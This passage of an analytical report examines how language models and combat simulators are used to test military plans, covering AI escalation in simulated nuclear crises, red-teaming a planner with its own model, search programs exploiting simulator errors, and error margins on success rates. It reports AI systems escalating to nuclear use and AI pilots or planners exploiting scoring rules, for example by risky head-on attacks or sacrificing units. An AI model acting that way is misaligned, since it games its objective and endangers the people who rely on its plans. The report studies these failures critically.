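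All three models were consistently more likely than the experts to favor holding fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon, but only to select targets. The simulated team members agreed with one another in what the researchers call "farcical harmony".

The players' described characters made no significant difference to their actions, which is the most serious problem for anyone who wants a model to play a particular leader. Teams of pacifists and teams of aggressive sociopaths chose much the same actions. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that changing the leaders' personalities did change how often war broke out in a crisis between two invented countries, with 20 runs for each of three combinations. Wolfe's proposal to add a profile of the leader might therefore work with some models and prompts and fail with others.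 A tester could find out by running the same crisis with very different profiles and checking whether the decisions change.

Playing an adversary is also harder than the task in Lamparth and colleagues' study. The experts and the models all played Americans, and the experts mostly had an American perspective. A model that matched them on every action might still play a Russian or Chinese commander poorly.

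### Why did Red use nuclear weapons?

Experts found ChatGPT's portrayal of Russia too restrained, but other studies have found that models escalate far too readily. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which five models each played eight countries and chose from 27 preset options. All five were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear war. League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) reports that in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), where models led opposing nuclear states, tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the simulated crises.

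League and Dawson expected the same when they put two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, into a crisis over a disputed border. In the first version of their game, the model players set their own goals and avoided war over several turns, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. In the second version, Red received additional tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear use.

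This suggests that the objective caused the escalation. League and Dawson attribute a rival explanation to Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, which is that models learn from texts containing much more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson acknowledge that they cannot tell which is right. They played each version only a few times, and even if a game ends in nuclear use half the time, three runs in a row will avoid it one time in eight. Their original game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, because the players had no set goals and could write any move instead of choosing from a menu. Either difference could explain why their first two versions stayed peaceful.

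Lamparth and colleagues have some evidence from many more runs, in which they compared games with and without three priorities from the president: protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. Adding the priorities made GPT-3.5 fire at Chinese vessels more often, despite the instruction to avoid escalation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not fire more often, but they less often chose to hold fire unless fired upon. Stated goals can therefore make a model more aggressive, as League and Dawson suspect, but the effect depends on the model, so both explanations could be partly true.

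A better experiment would have four versions, with and without an explicit objective and with and without a menu of moves. It would need to run each version dozens of times with several models and vary the wording, because *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed the models' decisions.

The question matters for plan testing because a tester normally gives Red the objective of defeating Blue's plan. If Red then uses nuclear weapons, either the plan or the instruction may have provoked it. Running different Blue plans under the same instruction would help show which. If Red escalates against every plan, the instruction or the model is more likely to be the cause.

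### Nine turns in a day

In January 2026, DVIDS, the US military's media service, reported that 32 students at the US Army Command and General Staff College in Fort Leavenworth had used a language-model tool to test courses of action in a one-day exercise. Each turn, the students described their actions, and the tool determined the results and returned about a page and a half on them, which the students reviewed and could question. Students and instructors had built the tool in little more than a week at no cost.

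The published measurements concern speed. The students completed nine turns, compared with about two in a normal day with dice. Each turn took about 20 minutes. The gain is useful because a staff that gets through more turns can follow a plan further or try more alternatives.

DVIDS also claims that the software uncovered blind spots in the COAs and deepened students' understanding of doctrine. It does not report how many blind spots there were, whether experienced officers agreed that they were real, or whether students using dice would have found them too. To test the claim, the college could give the same COAs to two groups of students, one using the software and the other using dice. Instructors could then grade the weaknesses each group found without knowing which group had found them.

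More turns can also mean more mistakes. A language model may let an attack succeed in one turn and fail in similar circumstances later, whereas a conventional simulator applies the same rules every time, so a tester can look for a faulty rule and correct it. Each turn starts from the previous result, so if the model wrongly destroys a bridge in turn two, the students could spend the next seven turns planning around its loss. Their reviews might catch the error, but DVIDS does not report how often they overruled the software.

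### Finding weaknesses and estimating the chance of success

Whether a simulated enemy has to be realistic depends on what the staff wants to learn. If the aim is to find weaknesses, Red should do whatever would hurt the plan most, including things the real enemy would probably never try. If the aim is to estimate the plan's chance of success, Red has to choose each action about as often as the real enemy would.

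In the depot example, a Red that looks for weaknesses closes the north road, which stops all of plan A but only half of plan B, the even split. Plan A's dependence on that road is a real weakness, however unlikely the enemy is to exploit it. To estimate the average delivery, the staff needs to know how often the enemy would close each road, assuming here that it always closes one of them.

| Chance that Red closes the north road | Plan A, average | Plan B, average |
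| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 80 t | 50 t |
| 50% | 50 t | 50 t |
| 80% | 20 t | 50 t |

If the real chance of the north road being closed is 20% and the simulated Red closes it 80% of the time, the test underestimates plan A by 60 tonnes and ranks the plans in the wrong order. A Red that always closes the road would give an even less accurate estimate, although it is the best choice for exposing the weakness.

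A Red that only looks for weaknesses can ignore the real enemy's habits and intentions, but it should have only the weapons, numbers and information that the enemy could have. If the enemy has no forces near the north road, simulating an attack there reveals nothing useful. Van Riper says that his staff had to justify every capability they wanted for Red, while Blue received weapons that would not exist by 2007. By his count, Blue fired 67 more anti-missile interceptors than it could have had.

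This distinction also explains much of the dispute over Millennium Challenge. Cash distinguished an opposing force, which fights Blue in an exercise, from a red team, which attacks the concept being tested from the day someone starts writing it. He said he wanted his concepts to fail so that he could find out why. Van Riper did the red team's job well, and for that job it did not matter whether a real commander would have acted as he did. Kernan's complaint would matter if someone used the strike to estimate the odds of losing a fleet. Once the controllers had scripted Red, the exercise was not suited to finding flaws in a concept or estimating those odds, though it could still train staffs and test equipment.

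Language models have not yet been shown to play the enemy well enough either to find a plan's weaknesses or to estimate its probability of success. The Arctic game produced an enemy that many of its judges found plausible, but nobody measured how hard it was to beat. In IFPV's air-attack tests, GLM-5 was an easier enemy than a simple script. A staff looking for weaknesses could still use such a model to suggest attacks, because officers can discard the silly ones and a single good suggestion may justify the effort. Officers can't filter the output in the same way when estimating a probability, because every unrealistic choice by the enemy distorts the average, and errors in the simulator's physics would distort it further.

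### The same model on both sides

A headquarters that uses a language model to write plans may be tempted to have the same model play the enemy. This is convenient, especially on a classified network where only one model is approved, and the enemy improves whenever the planner does. A copy of the planner may also predict the planner's decisions well. The attacker that beat the Go program KataGo benefited from that kind of prediction.

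The main argument against using the same model for both sides is that Blue and Red may share blind spots. If the model doesn't account for an attack on the fuel depot when it writes Blue's plan, it may not try that attack when it plays Red. KataGo's self-play probably missed the ring attack for a similar reason. Van Riper's controllers made the same kind of mistake when they assumed that Red would communicate like Blue.

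Suppose a model overlooks 30% of the weaknesses in its plans. If a copy of that model plays Red and overlooks the same ones, 30% go undetected. If a different model plays Red and also overlooks 30%, but independently, only 9% go undetected. The real figure for two different models is probably in between, because companies train their models on much of the same text.

Models from different companies also seem to have different strategic tendencies. *AI Arms and Influence* describes a tournament of repeated games in which models made nearly 32,000 decisions to cooperate or betray. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it hurt them badly, and Anthropic's Claude adapted to its opponent. Payne saw similar tendencies in newer models during his simulated nuclear crises. A planner tested only against a cooperative copy of itself might look safe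 but still do badly against a ruthless enemy.

Huang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by not letting GLM-5 play against its own plans, but they did not measure how much difference that made. A staff could measure it fairly easily by testing the same plans against a copy of the planner, models from two or three other companies, and a human Red, then counting the weaknesses that the copy missed and the others found. If there were hardly any, the convenience of using one model might be worth the risk.

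## Whether the simulator can be believed

Even a realistic simulated enemy fights in a simulated world that may be wrong. The roads may carry too much, the missiles may hit too often, or the commanders may retreat too early. An error that affects every plan equally is fairly harmless when a staff only wants to know which plan is best. If the depot's simulator makes all trucks 10% too fast, both plans look better than they are, but their order probably stays the same. If it makes only the north road too fast, it favours the plan that depends on that road, and extra runs won't correct the error.

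### Why a search program finds the errors

A plan's simulated score is its true value plus the simulator's error for that plan. The plan with the highest score therefore tends to be both good and overrated by the simulator. As a program compares more plans, the top plan's true value and the simulator's overestimate of it both tend to grow.

Suppose the true values of the candidate plans average 100, the errors average zero, and both follow independent bell curves with a standard deviation of 10.

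| Plans compared | Winner's average simulated score | Winner's average true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 112 | 106 |
| 100 | 135 | 118 |
| 10,000 | 154 | 127 |

Searching more plans is still worthwhile here, since going from three plans to 10,000 raises the winner's true value from 106 to 127. But the score overstates that value by 6 points with three plans and by 27 with 10,000. If the errors varied three times as much as the true values, nine tenths of the winner's lead would be error, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 plans would have a true value of about 112.

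Real simulators are probably worse than this example, because their errors cluster around particular omissions instead of occurring at random. One such omission is the missing road limit that let plan C deliver 120 tonnes on a 100-tonne road. A search program that finds one plan exploiting an omission will find others, so the whole shortlist may share the same fault.

### A small battle in which more troops can lose

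A simulator can also rank plans badly even if its code is correct. Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991), in *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, demonstrated this at RAND with a very simple model of combat. They called a model non-monotonic if strengthening one side can worsen that side's result. The 1997 journal version, which has the same title, explains that few modellers claim to predict the outcome of a battle, but many claim that their models can identify the better of two options. That claim fails if extra combat power can lead to a worse outcome.

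Vinyard (2001), in *Reducing non-monotonicities in combat models*, sets out the rules in full. At each step, the two sides wear each other down:

Blue's next strength = B − R/2048

Red's next strength = R − B/512

Each Blue soldier does four times as much damage as each Red one. Without reinforcements, 4B² − R² stays almost constant, where B and R are the current strengths of the two sides, so 310 Blue soldiers are an even match for 620 Red ones. This is Lanchester's square law, named after the British engineer who proposed it, and it makes fighting power grow with the square of numbers.

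Each side also has five reserve blocks of 300 soldiers, which arrive 70 steps after it calls for them. Fixed thresholds replace the commanders' decisions.

| Decision | Blue | Red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Call for reserves | R/B is 4 or more, or Blue is below 80% of its starting strength | R/B is 2.5 or less, or Red is below 80% of its starting strength |
| Withdraw and lose | R/B is 10 or more, or Blue is below 70% | R/B is 1.5 or less, or Red is below 70% |

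In this example, Blue starts with 310 soldiers and each call brings one block. The next table shows two battles under these rules. Red starts the second battle with ten more soldiers.

| Red starts with | Step | Red | Blue | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 770 | 0 | 770.0 | 310.0 | R/B is 2.48, so Red calls for reserves |
| 770 | 70 | 1,029.4 | 284.4 | Red's reserves arrive |
| 770 | 144 | 990.9 | 247.9 | Blue falls below 80% and calls for reserves |
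| 770 | 209 | 961.4 | 216.9 | Blue falls below 70% and withdraws |
| 780 | 0 | 780.0 | 310.0 | R/B is 2.52, so Red does not call |
| 780 | 174 | 685.4 | 247.9 | Blue falls below 80% and calls for reserves |
| 780 | 244 | 653.0 | 525.0 | Blue's reserves arrive, R/B drops to 1.24 and Red withdraws |

Red wins with 770 soldiers and loses with 780. With 780, Red has slightly too many soldiers to qualify for early help, so it fights the first 244 steps alone. When Red has 770, Blue gives up five steps before its own reserves are due.

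A tester could easily miss this behaviour. Vinyard ran the model for 69,451 combinations of starting strengths. With 900 Blue soldiers, the model behaves sensibly, and Red wins once it has about 2,800 soldiers. With 450 Blue soldiers, the winner changes back and forth many times as Red grows from 700 to 1,800. He then varied the other settings and plotted 144 sets of results, and 78 of them contained reversals.

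Dewar and colleagues connect the reversals to chaos in the mathematical sense, where tiny differences grow until they change the outcome. Even the computer's rounding can change it. Vinyard ran a version without withdrawals twice, once with the usual 17 digits of precision and once with more. After 3,278 steps, the force ratios in the two runs differed by more than one, which is easily enough to determine whether a side calls for reserves.

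### Attempts to repair the model

One critic, Cooper, blamed the withdrawal rule. According to Vinyard, Cooper showed that the reversals disappear if each side counts its reserves before deciding to withdraw. The example supports him, because Red gives up the second battle with all 1,500 of its reserves unused, which few real commanders would do. If he is right, the experiment mainly shows the danger of using crude rules for commanders' decisions.

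Large models contain many such rules, though, and nobody can inspect all their combinations. Vinyard reports that analysts found reversals in Vector-in-Command, a much larger US Army model, and then confirmed that its code and data were correct. Dewar and colleagues had warned that reversals could occur in larger models too.

Another remedy is to add randomness, so that the probability of an outcome changes gradually around a threshold instead of the outcome changing abruptly. This can work, but Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, warns that the result depends on where the modeller adds randomness and how much. Vinyard likewise found that randomising the rates at which soldiers inflict losses reduced his measure of non-monotonicity by four orders of magnitude on average, while some other combinations increased it by two.

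His best result needs some caution. He describes the random loss rates as having a standard deviation of one tenth of the square root of the mean. For the rate of 1/2048, that standard deviation is about 4.5 times the mean, so roughly four draws in ten would be negative and would add soldiers to a force under fire. He may have described the formula loosely, but if he used it as written, the smoother results could come from noise that overwhelmed the effects of the simulated combat.

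An easy precaution is to rerun the winning plan with slightly more and slightly fewer troops, and with small changes in timing. If the result flips, either the win depends on a threshold in the software or the real operation would be just as sensitive to small changes, and a staff should want to know about either.

### The "base of sand"

In the same year that Dewar and colleagues studied what follows from a model's rules, Davis and Blumenthal (1991) examined where such rules come from in *The Base of Sand Problem*. They argued that the US Defense Department was buying faster computers and better networks for models whose assumptions about combat had little evidence behind them. Both were insiders who had built and used such models, and they considered the department's whole approach "fatally flawed".

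They complained mainly that little money went into collecting data on how combat works. Organisations instead accepted a model if it gave the same answers as the old one but faster, if it agreed with the impressions of the most senior officer concerned, or if it ran on the existing databases. A new model could therefore repeat an error in the old one and pass because of it.

Combat simulations can mislead the people who rely on them. Some wargames divided the map into large hexagons, each with a single average terrain, so officers wrongly learned that they could not cross regions that real troops could cross. Other games understated the effects of surprise and fast manoeuvre, so officers learned that an attack always needs a big advantage in numbers. When NATO wanted to know in 1989 how few divisions could hold its front, estimates ranged from 15 to 45, and the people presenting them did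 not at first mention the disagreement. In November 1990, when the United States was considering an attack on Iraqi forces in Kuwait, most analysts had models built for defence.

In their view, adding detail did not solve the problem. A model that calculates every duel between weapons needs many more numbers, and if those are guesses, the result can be worse. Some detailed models predicted losses far higher than any army had ever suffered. This matters for current hopes for "high-fidelity" simulators, because "fidelity" often refers to how much a simulator includes, not how well anyone has checked it.

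Davis and Blumenthal wanted to keep using models to organise knowledge and explore possibilities. They proposed an Office of Military Science to sponsor experiments, historical research, interviews with experienced officers and comparisons between models. They noted that small teams of analysts had long worked around the flaws because they knew what their models left out, but the danger grew when people used a model as a black box. A search program is a more extreme case, because the score is the only information it receives about the model.

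Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver reported in a later review, *Combat Modeling Issues*, that the department now accepted the need for new models to represent the effects of command, communications and intelligence systems. But they complained that many other discussions had not converged and had too often become arguments over labels, such as whether a model was "deterministic". The practical problem also persists. In 2026, Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* mentioned an Army air-defence unit that built its own AI tool after realising that its usual wargaming method gave unrealistic estimates of casualties and destroyed equipment.

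### Comparisons with real battles

The standard equations have matched historical battles poorly. The Dupuy Institute, an American organisation that studies historical combat data, compared the ratio of forces with the ratio of losses in battles from 1600 to 1900 and from 1904 to 1991. It found no significant change in this relationship between the two periods, although Lanchester thought modern weapons had changed it, because soldiers with long-range weapons can concentrate their fire on a smaller enemy. The institute also found little support for his square law, which the equations in the RAND experiment and some much larger models follow.

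Davis and Blumenthal point out that raw force ratios have historically had no relation to who won, but that the data make sense once a model also accounts for terrain, preparation, training and organisation. Some of these values may be unknown before the battle. An analyst studying a past battle can choose a training value that explains the result, but a staff testing a plan has to choose one before the result is known. A model that describes old battles well may therefore still predict new ones poorly.

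A fair test would have one group set all the inputs without knowing the outcomes, and then compare the predictions with the results. Even this test would need reliable records. Anderson (1998), in *More on the QJM/TNDM Italian Battles*, went back to Allied and German documents on the Battle of Salerno because analysts were arguing over the Italian battles used to test one combat model. If the records give the wrong number of troops, a model will look more or less accurate than it is.

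Historical battles also show only what happened under the plan the commander chose. A simulator may reproduce a battle and still be wrong about the alternative plans a staff wants to compare. And no old battle can confirm how a new drone or jammer will perform.

### What accreditation means

The US Defense Department's formal rules for deciding when to rely on a simulator involve three steps. Verification checks that the program does what its designers intended, validation compares it with the real world, and accreditation is an official decision to accept it for a stated use.

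The RAND model shows why verification is not enough. A program that followed the model's thresholds perfectly would pass verification, but a staff still should not use it to decide how many troops to send.

DoD (2024) sets the current general policy in Instruction 5000.61, which took effect on 17 September 2024 and replaced a 2009 version. It assigns responsibility for verification, validation and accreditation, and makes the Defense Intelligence Agency the final authority on validating how models represent foreign forces. This gives an agency outside the modelling team a say over the simulated enemy's numbers and weapons, but judging how a real enemy would decide to use them is a separate, harder problem.

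Stricter rules cover weapons testing. DoD's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) took effect on 9 December 2024 and replaced several older memoranda. Earlier guidance from the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, gives an idea of the standard. Under that guidance, testers should compare live data with the simulator's output statistically, and support the results with expert review and comparison with other models. If extraordinary circumstances rule out a statistical comparison, they must explain why and justify the alternative.

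Testers can check a missile simulator by firing real missiles and comparing where they land with its predictions. Nobody can collect such data for a campaign plan in advance, so the exception in the guidance would become the normal case. The staff would then rely mostly on expert opinion and on other models that may share the simulator's assumptions.

Accreditation covers only a stated use because an error that is harmless in one use can invalidate the results in another. Suppose the depot's simulator predicts convoy times to within five minutes for loads of up to 100 tonnes. An official could reasonably accredit it for estimating arrival times for such loads. That evidence would not justify using it to estimate times for 500-tonne loads, predict the effect of an attack, or judge which of two plans is safer. The simulator's lack of a capacity limit would not affect the accredited estimates,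 because no convoy exceeded the real limit.

Attaching a search program to a simulator changes how the simulator is used, even if the simulator itself stays the same. An official who accredits a simulator for comparing three plans written by officers can assume that the plans will be fairly ordinary. A program that tries 10,000 plans will try some that no officer would write, and the evidence supporting the simulator may not cover them. A careful accreditation would state the range of forces, loads, distances and tactics that the evidence covers, and the software would flag any winning plan outside that range.

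Davis and Blumenthal disliked the word "validation" because it suggests more certainty than combat models can offer. They thought that the office sponsoring a study should judge whether a model suits it, and that central accreditation would lead to "bureaucratic mischief". But a sponsor who likes a result has little reason to look hard for faults in the model that produced it. Publishing the evidence about a model, including disagreements over that evidence, would reduce this problem without requiring a central office to approve every model.

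### SCEPTER's two stages

DARPA's SCEPTER programme uses its fast, simplified models only to shortlist plans for trusted simulators and human reviewers. Breaking Defense's *3 ways DARPA aims to tame ‘strategic chaos’ with AI* describes how three contractors approached the first stage.

Charles River Analytics combines machine learning with rules of thumb written by people, which limit the options considered, as a driver chooses between left, right and straight on rather than every possible angle. Parallax has military experts draw flowcharts of events and the plausible responses to each. One, by a retired Air Force master sergeant, has almost a thousand events. BAE Systems runs an existing military simulator many times and trains a simpler model on the output. Experts then judge which details the simpler model can leave out.

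The flowcharts limit what the search can find. If the master sergeant never thought of a response, no plan will use it or prepare for it. BAE's method has a different weakness, because its model learns from a simulator and will copy that simulator's mistakes.

The second stage should catch plans that profit only from the simplification, but three other kinds of error can get through:

- If both models ignore road capacity, plan C passes both.
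- If the fast model underrates a good plan, the plan never reaches the trusted simulator.
- If all the winners profit from the same error, the second stage may reject every one and leave the staff with nothing.

To find plans that the fast model underrates, DARPA could send some randomly chosen plans to the trusted simulator along with the winners. If several of them beat the winners there, the fast model is discarding good plans. RAND used a similar design in an early 1990s note on models with different levels of detail, running identical combat situations through several models and comparing the predicted losses and victors.

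Human review is the last safeguard, and it is most useful for errors that both models share. An officer may know that a bridge cannot carry a tank even if no database records it. But DARPA wants the search to find surprising plans. A plan can surprise an officer because it is clever or because it exploits a fault in the simulator, and at first the two kinds of plan look the same. The reviewer needs to know which simulated event made the plan succeed, and then whether that event could happen in reality.

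Very little is public about how well SCEPTER works. DARPA has published speeds and numbers of agents, but apparently not how many winning plans still succeeded in the trusted simulator, how far their scores fell, or how officers rated them. Aaron Kofford, a DARPA programme manager, told Breaking Defense soon after the contracts began that the project was still at the "can this possibly work?" stage, and that military planners would judge whether its output was useful. The most informative figure would be the fall in score between the two stages, because it would show how much of a plan's apparent quality came from the simplification.

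### DISCORD adds live data

DARPA's *DISCORD* (2026) programme is meant to produce tactics during an operation and revise them as the situation changes. It would feed live sensor data into a high-fidelity simulation and offer the commander several different strategies instead of a single best one. DARPA published the call for proposals on 15 May 2026 and closed it on 9 July, so it is too early for results.

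Live data can correct the facts that a simulation starts from. If a sensor shows that Red has moved a battery, the software can plan around the new position. Updating those facts does not correct the simulator's rules, so a simulator that overestimates jamming will still overestimate it. DISCORD could also use live data to correct the rules, by recording what the simulator predicts for the next ten minutes and comparing that with what happens. DARPA does not say in its public description whether DISCORD will do this.

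A varied set of plans offers some protection against simulator error. If one plan depends on jamming and another on speed, a mistake in how the simulator models jamming ruins only the first. But plans that look different can still share an assumption, for example if they all need the same satellite link. A useful measure of variety would therefore include what each plan depends on as well as its routes and timing.

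### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Air combat offers a rare chance to see how software developed in a simulator performs outside it. In August 2020, DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between eight teams whose AI pilots flew simulated F-16s in close-range gun fights. The winning AI, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator, where the pilot wore a virtual-reality headset.

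The result was evidence that the AI could fly and aim well in that simulator. But the contest gave the AI the exact position, speed and direction of the other aircraft at every moment, which no pilot has, while the human had to look for the AI's aircraft. A real pilot can lose sight of the enemy behind the wing, in the sun or in cloud, and instruments give readings with errors and delays.

The gun was simplified too. An aircraft damaged its opponent by keeping it within a set range and inside a narrow cone in front of the attacker's nose. This rule rewards very fine corrections of aim, which suit a computer, and leaves out much of what happens to real bullets.

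Heron's AI won largely with head-on gun attacks, in which the two aircraft fly at each other and one fires just before they pass. Air Force training rules forbid these attacks because they risk a collision. The human pilot had spent years learning to avoid them, but nobody had given the AI the same rule.

A training rule does not bind a pilot in war, so breaking one is not enough reason to dismiss the attacks. They should be judged by whether they would be worth the risk with real aircraft. A real collision may kill the pilot and destroy both jets, while a simulated one does no harm. An AI that has learned only from simulated wins will weigh that risk according to how it was scored, in the same way that COA-GPT's plans could gain points by sacrificing units.

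### What changed in the X-62A

DARPA and the Air Force next moved AI pilots into the X-62A, a modified F-16 that test pilots can program to fly like other aircraft. The first flights took place in December 2022, with safety pilots on board who could take control. At first, the AI fought only simulated opponents. DARPA reported no major problems but said some results differed from those in simulation.

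By September 2023, the teams had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That month, the X-62A flew the first dogfights between an AI-controlled jet and a crewed F-16. The dogfights began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to head-on passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour.

The AI now had to follow safety rules that it had been free to ignore in 2020, which meant keeping its distance, staying within the limits of the airframe and avoiding the ground. Two crews were at risk if it failed. According to DARPA, the safety pilots never had to switch it off during the dogfights. The flights show that an AI can fight safely within the rules, but they can't be used to test the 5–0 result because DARPA has not published who won.

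They also left some unrealistic information in place. The X-62A had no radar of its own at the time, so the AI apparently relied on position data that the other aircraft sent, which an enemy would not provide.

The move from simulator to aircraft went fairly well partly because the physics of an F-16 is unusually well known. Engineers have decades of flight data, and after each flight they could compare the aircraft's path with the predicted one and correct the software before the next. A plan for a whole battle is harder to check this way because it depends on hundreds of units, on tired and frightened people, and on an enemy who will not repeat the battle so that the staff can correct the simulator. A staff can still check the parts it can measure. It can drive a loaded convoy to the forward base, time the trip and the bridge crossing, and compare both times with the simulator's figures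 before trusting a plan that depends on them.

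## How to read a success rate

Even a perfect simulator would give only an estimate of a plan's success rate, because a tester can do only a limited number of runs. If a plan truly succeeds half the time, 75 runs will usually produce between 29 and 46 successes, a measured rate of 39% to 61%.

The tables for IFPV, the Chinese system that tests air-attack plans against an enemy that predicts, are good practice material. Huang and colleagues give no margins of error in them, so all the IFPV run counts, margins and averages below are this report's own calculations from their published figures.

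### Counting the runs

The IFPV paper's appendix gives 100 runs per plan. A hundred runs can produce only whole percentages, but the tables contain rates such as 54.67% and 1.33%. Those are 41/75 and 1/75, and every other rate in the comparison between No_Brain, the scripted enemy, and the predicting enemy is also a multiple of 1/75, so each rate probably comes from 75 runs.

The same trick works on the other tables.

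| Published rates | Runs per rate that fit the decimals |
| --- | --- |
| Language models' plans against No_Brain or the predicting enemy | 75 |
| Language models' plans against GLM-5 | 3 to 15 |
| IFPV's own plans against the predicting enemy | 50 or 100 |
| Seven plans, enemy without a world model | 50 |
| Seven plans, world model with ordinary training | 10 |
| Seven plans, world model with extra weight on bombers | 15 |
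| IFPV with and without each planning agent | 100 |

The most surprising row is for GLM-5, the language model that commanded Red in some tests. Qwen's plans in the easy setting had a 66.67% success rate against it, with an average of 0.67 aircraft lost and 62.33 shots fired. All three figures are consistent with three runs, so the success rate apparently reflects two successes and one failure.

### The margin of error

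For a success rate s from n independent runs, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas:

standard error = √(s × (1 − s) / n)

95% interval = s ± 1.96 × standard error

Miller, who works at the AI company Anthropic, wrote about language models answering test questions, but the same arithmetic applies to simulated battles. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated tests. In the difficult setting, Gemini's plans succeeded in 41 of 75 runs against No_Brain, or 54.67%. The standard error is 5.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 11 points either side of that rate, from roughly 43% to 66%.

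The margin for a difference is larger because both rates are uncertain:

standard error of a difference = √(first standard error² + second standard error²)

Against the predicting enemy, the same plans succeeded in 38 of 75 runs, or 50.67%. That is 4 points lower, give or take 16, so the predicting enemy might have lowered the true success rate by as much as 20 points or raised it by as much as 12.

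| Plans | Fall in success against the predicting enemy | Margin (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini, easy | 10.7 points | ± 16 |
| Gemini, difficult | 4.0 points | ± 16 |
| DeepSeek, easy | 9.3 points | ± 16 |
| DeepSeek, difficult | 12.0 points | ± 16 |
| These four together | 9.0 points | ± 8 |
| All eight pairs of rates | 5.3 points | ± 5 |

None of the four comparisons is convincing alone. Together they have 300 runs against each enemy, with 174 successes against No_Brain and 147 against the predicting enemy, and the margin of error on the difference just excludes zero. Leaving out the two weaker models is defensible because their plans mostly failed against the script as well. But picking rows after seeing the results can make an effect look bigger, so the last line of the table includes all eight. The predicting enemy is probably harder to beat, but how much harder is still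 very uncertain.

A margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so narrowing it from ± 16 to ± 4 takes 16 times as many runs, or 1,200 against each enemy.

A tester can see this noise by running the same test twice with different random draws. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for analysing language-model tests, warns that one model's scores can differ between runs by more than the reported gap between two models. Likewise, if a plan's true success rate is 50%, the rates measured in two sets of 75 runs against the same enemy will differ by four percentage points or more about two thirds of the time.

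### Three runs, six runs and none that failed

The simple formula fails badly for very small samples. DeepSeek's plans in the difficult setting had a success rate of 100% against GLM-5, apparently from six runs. With s = 1 the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would mean that six runs were enough to remove all uncertainty.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on 80,000 artificial sets of results whose true success rates they knew. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, is the basis for the formula.) Even with 100 items in a set, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100% and doesn't shrink to zero width when every run succeeds or every run fails. The Wilson interval runs from 61% to 100% for six successes in six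 runs, and from 21% to 94% for two in three.

This makes the individual GLM-5 rates nearly useless, but the finding that GLM-5 was an easier enemy than the script is better supported. If the inferred run counts are right, plans succeeded in 40 of 54 runs against GLM-5. The same mix of plans would have succeeded in about 27 runs at No_Brain's rates. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large if the runs are independent.

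A plan can pass every test run and still have some chance of failure. If that chance is p per run, the tester needs about 3/p runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, just as Red needs about 3/p random replies to find a weakness. By the same calculation, known as the rule of three, the true failure rate after n runs without a failure could still be as high as about 3/n. After 100 such runs, it could be as high as about 3%.

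Whether a 3% failure rate matters depends on how often Blue will use the plan. A staff might well accept it for a single raid. But a supply convoy that runs every day for a month has a 60% chance of at least one failure at that rate, assuming the days are independent. The tester would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in a thousand. Even then, the limit would apply only to the enemy and conditions in the test.

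### Many runs of a few plans

These margins assume that every run is independent, which is doubtful if all the runs came from a few plans. Huang and colleagues do not appear to state how many plans each language model wrote. Seventy-five runs could be 75 plans flown once each, or five plans flown 15 times each.

Miller discusses the same problem in reading tests with several questions about one passage. If a model misunderstands the passage, it gets several questions wrong at once. On one such test, the correct standard error was about three times the simple one. For groups of equal size, the adjustment is:

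margin multiplier = √(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per plan, and ρ measures how alike runs of the same plan are, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different plans) to 1 (identical results). With 15 runs for each of five plans and a hypothetical ρ of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.95, and a margin of 11 points becomes 22. If ρ were 1, the 75 runs would give as much information as five independent runs. ρ was probably close to 1 in the COA-GPT trial in StarCraft II, which ran ten nearly identical battles for each of five plans.

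Whether the adjustment is needed depends on the question being asked. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a system's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two systems can differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second. More runs of the same five plans will show how well those five do, but finding out how well the software's plans do in general takes more plans.

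The claim that IFPV writes better plans than Gemini 3.1 Pro is of the second kind. IFPV's average success rate against the predicting enemy was 61%, compared with 49.33% for Gemini, a lead of about 12 points. The simple margin of error is between 10 and 12 points, depending on whether IFPV's plans were run 200 or 100 times in total across the two settings. If those runs came from only a handful of plans, the true margin of error could easily be larger than the lead.

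### Using the same random draws twice

A tester can compare results against two simulated enemies more precisely, without adding runs, by using the same random seeds for both. A seed is the number that starts the simulator's random number generator, and the same seed produces the same sequence of draws. The tester runs each seed once against each enemy and compares the results pair by pair. Some seeds produce easier conditions for Blue than others, and pairing removes much of that variation from the comparison.

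Take Gemini's 41 successes against the script and 38 against the predicting enemy. Suppose, with an invented breakdown, that the 75 seeds fell out like this:

| | Succeeds against the predicting enemy | Fails against the predicting enemy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeds against the script | 35 seeds | 6 seeds |
| Fails against the script | 3 seeds | 31 seeds |

The difference is still 4 points. But the two enemies gave different results for only nine seeds, and the margin now depends on those nine:

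margin = 1.96 × √(9 − (6 − 3)² / 75) / 75 = 7.8 points

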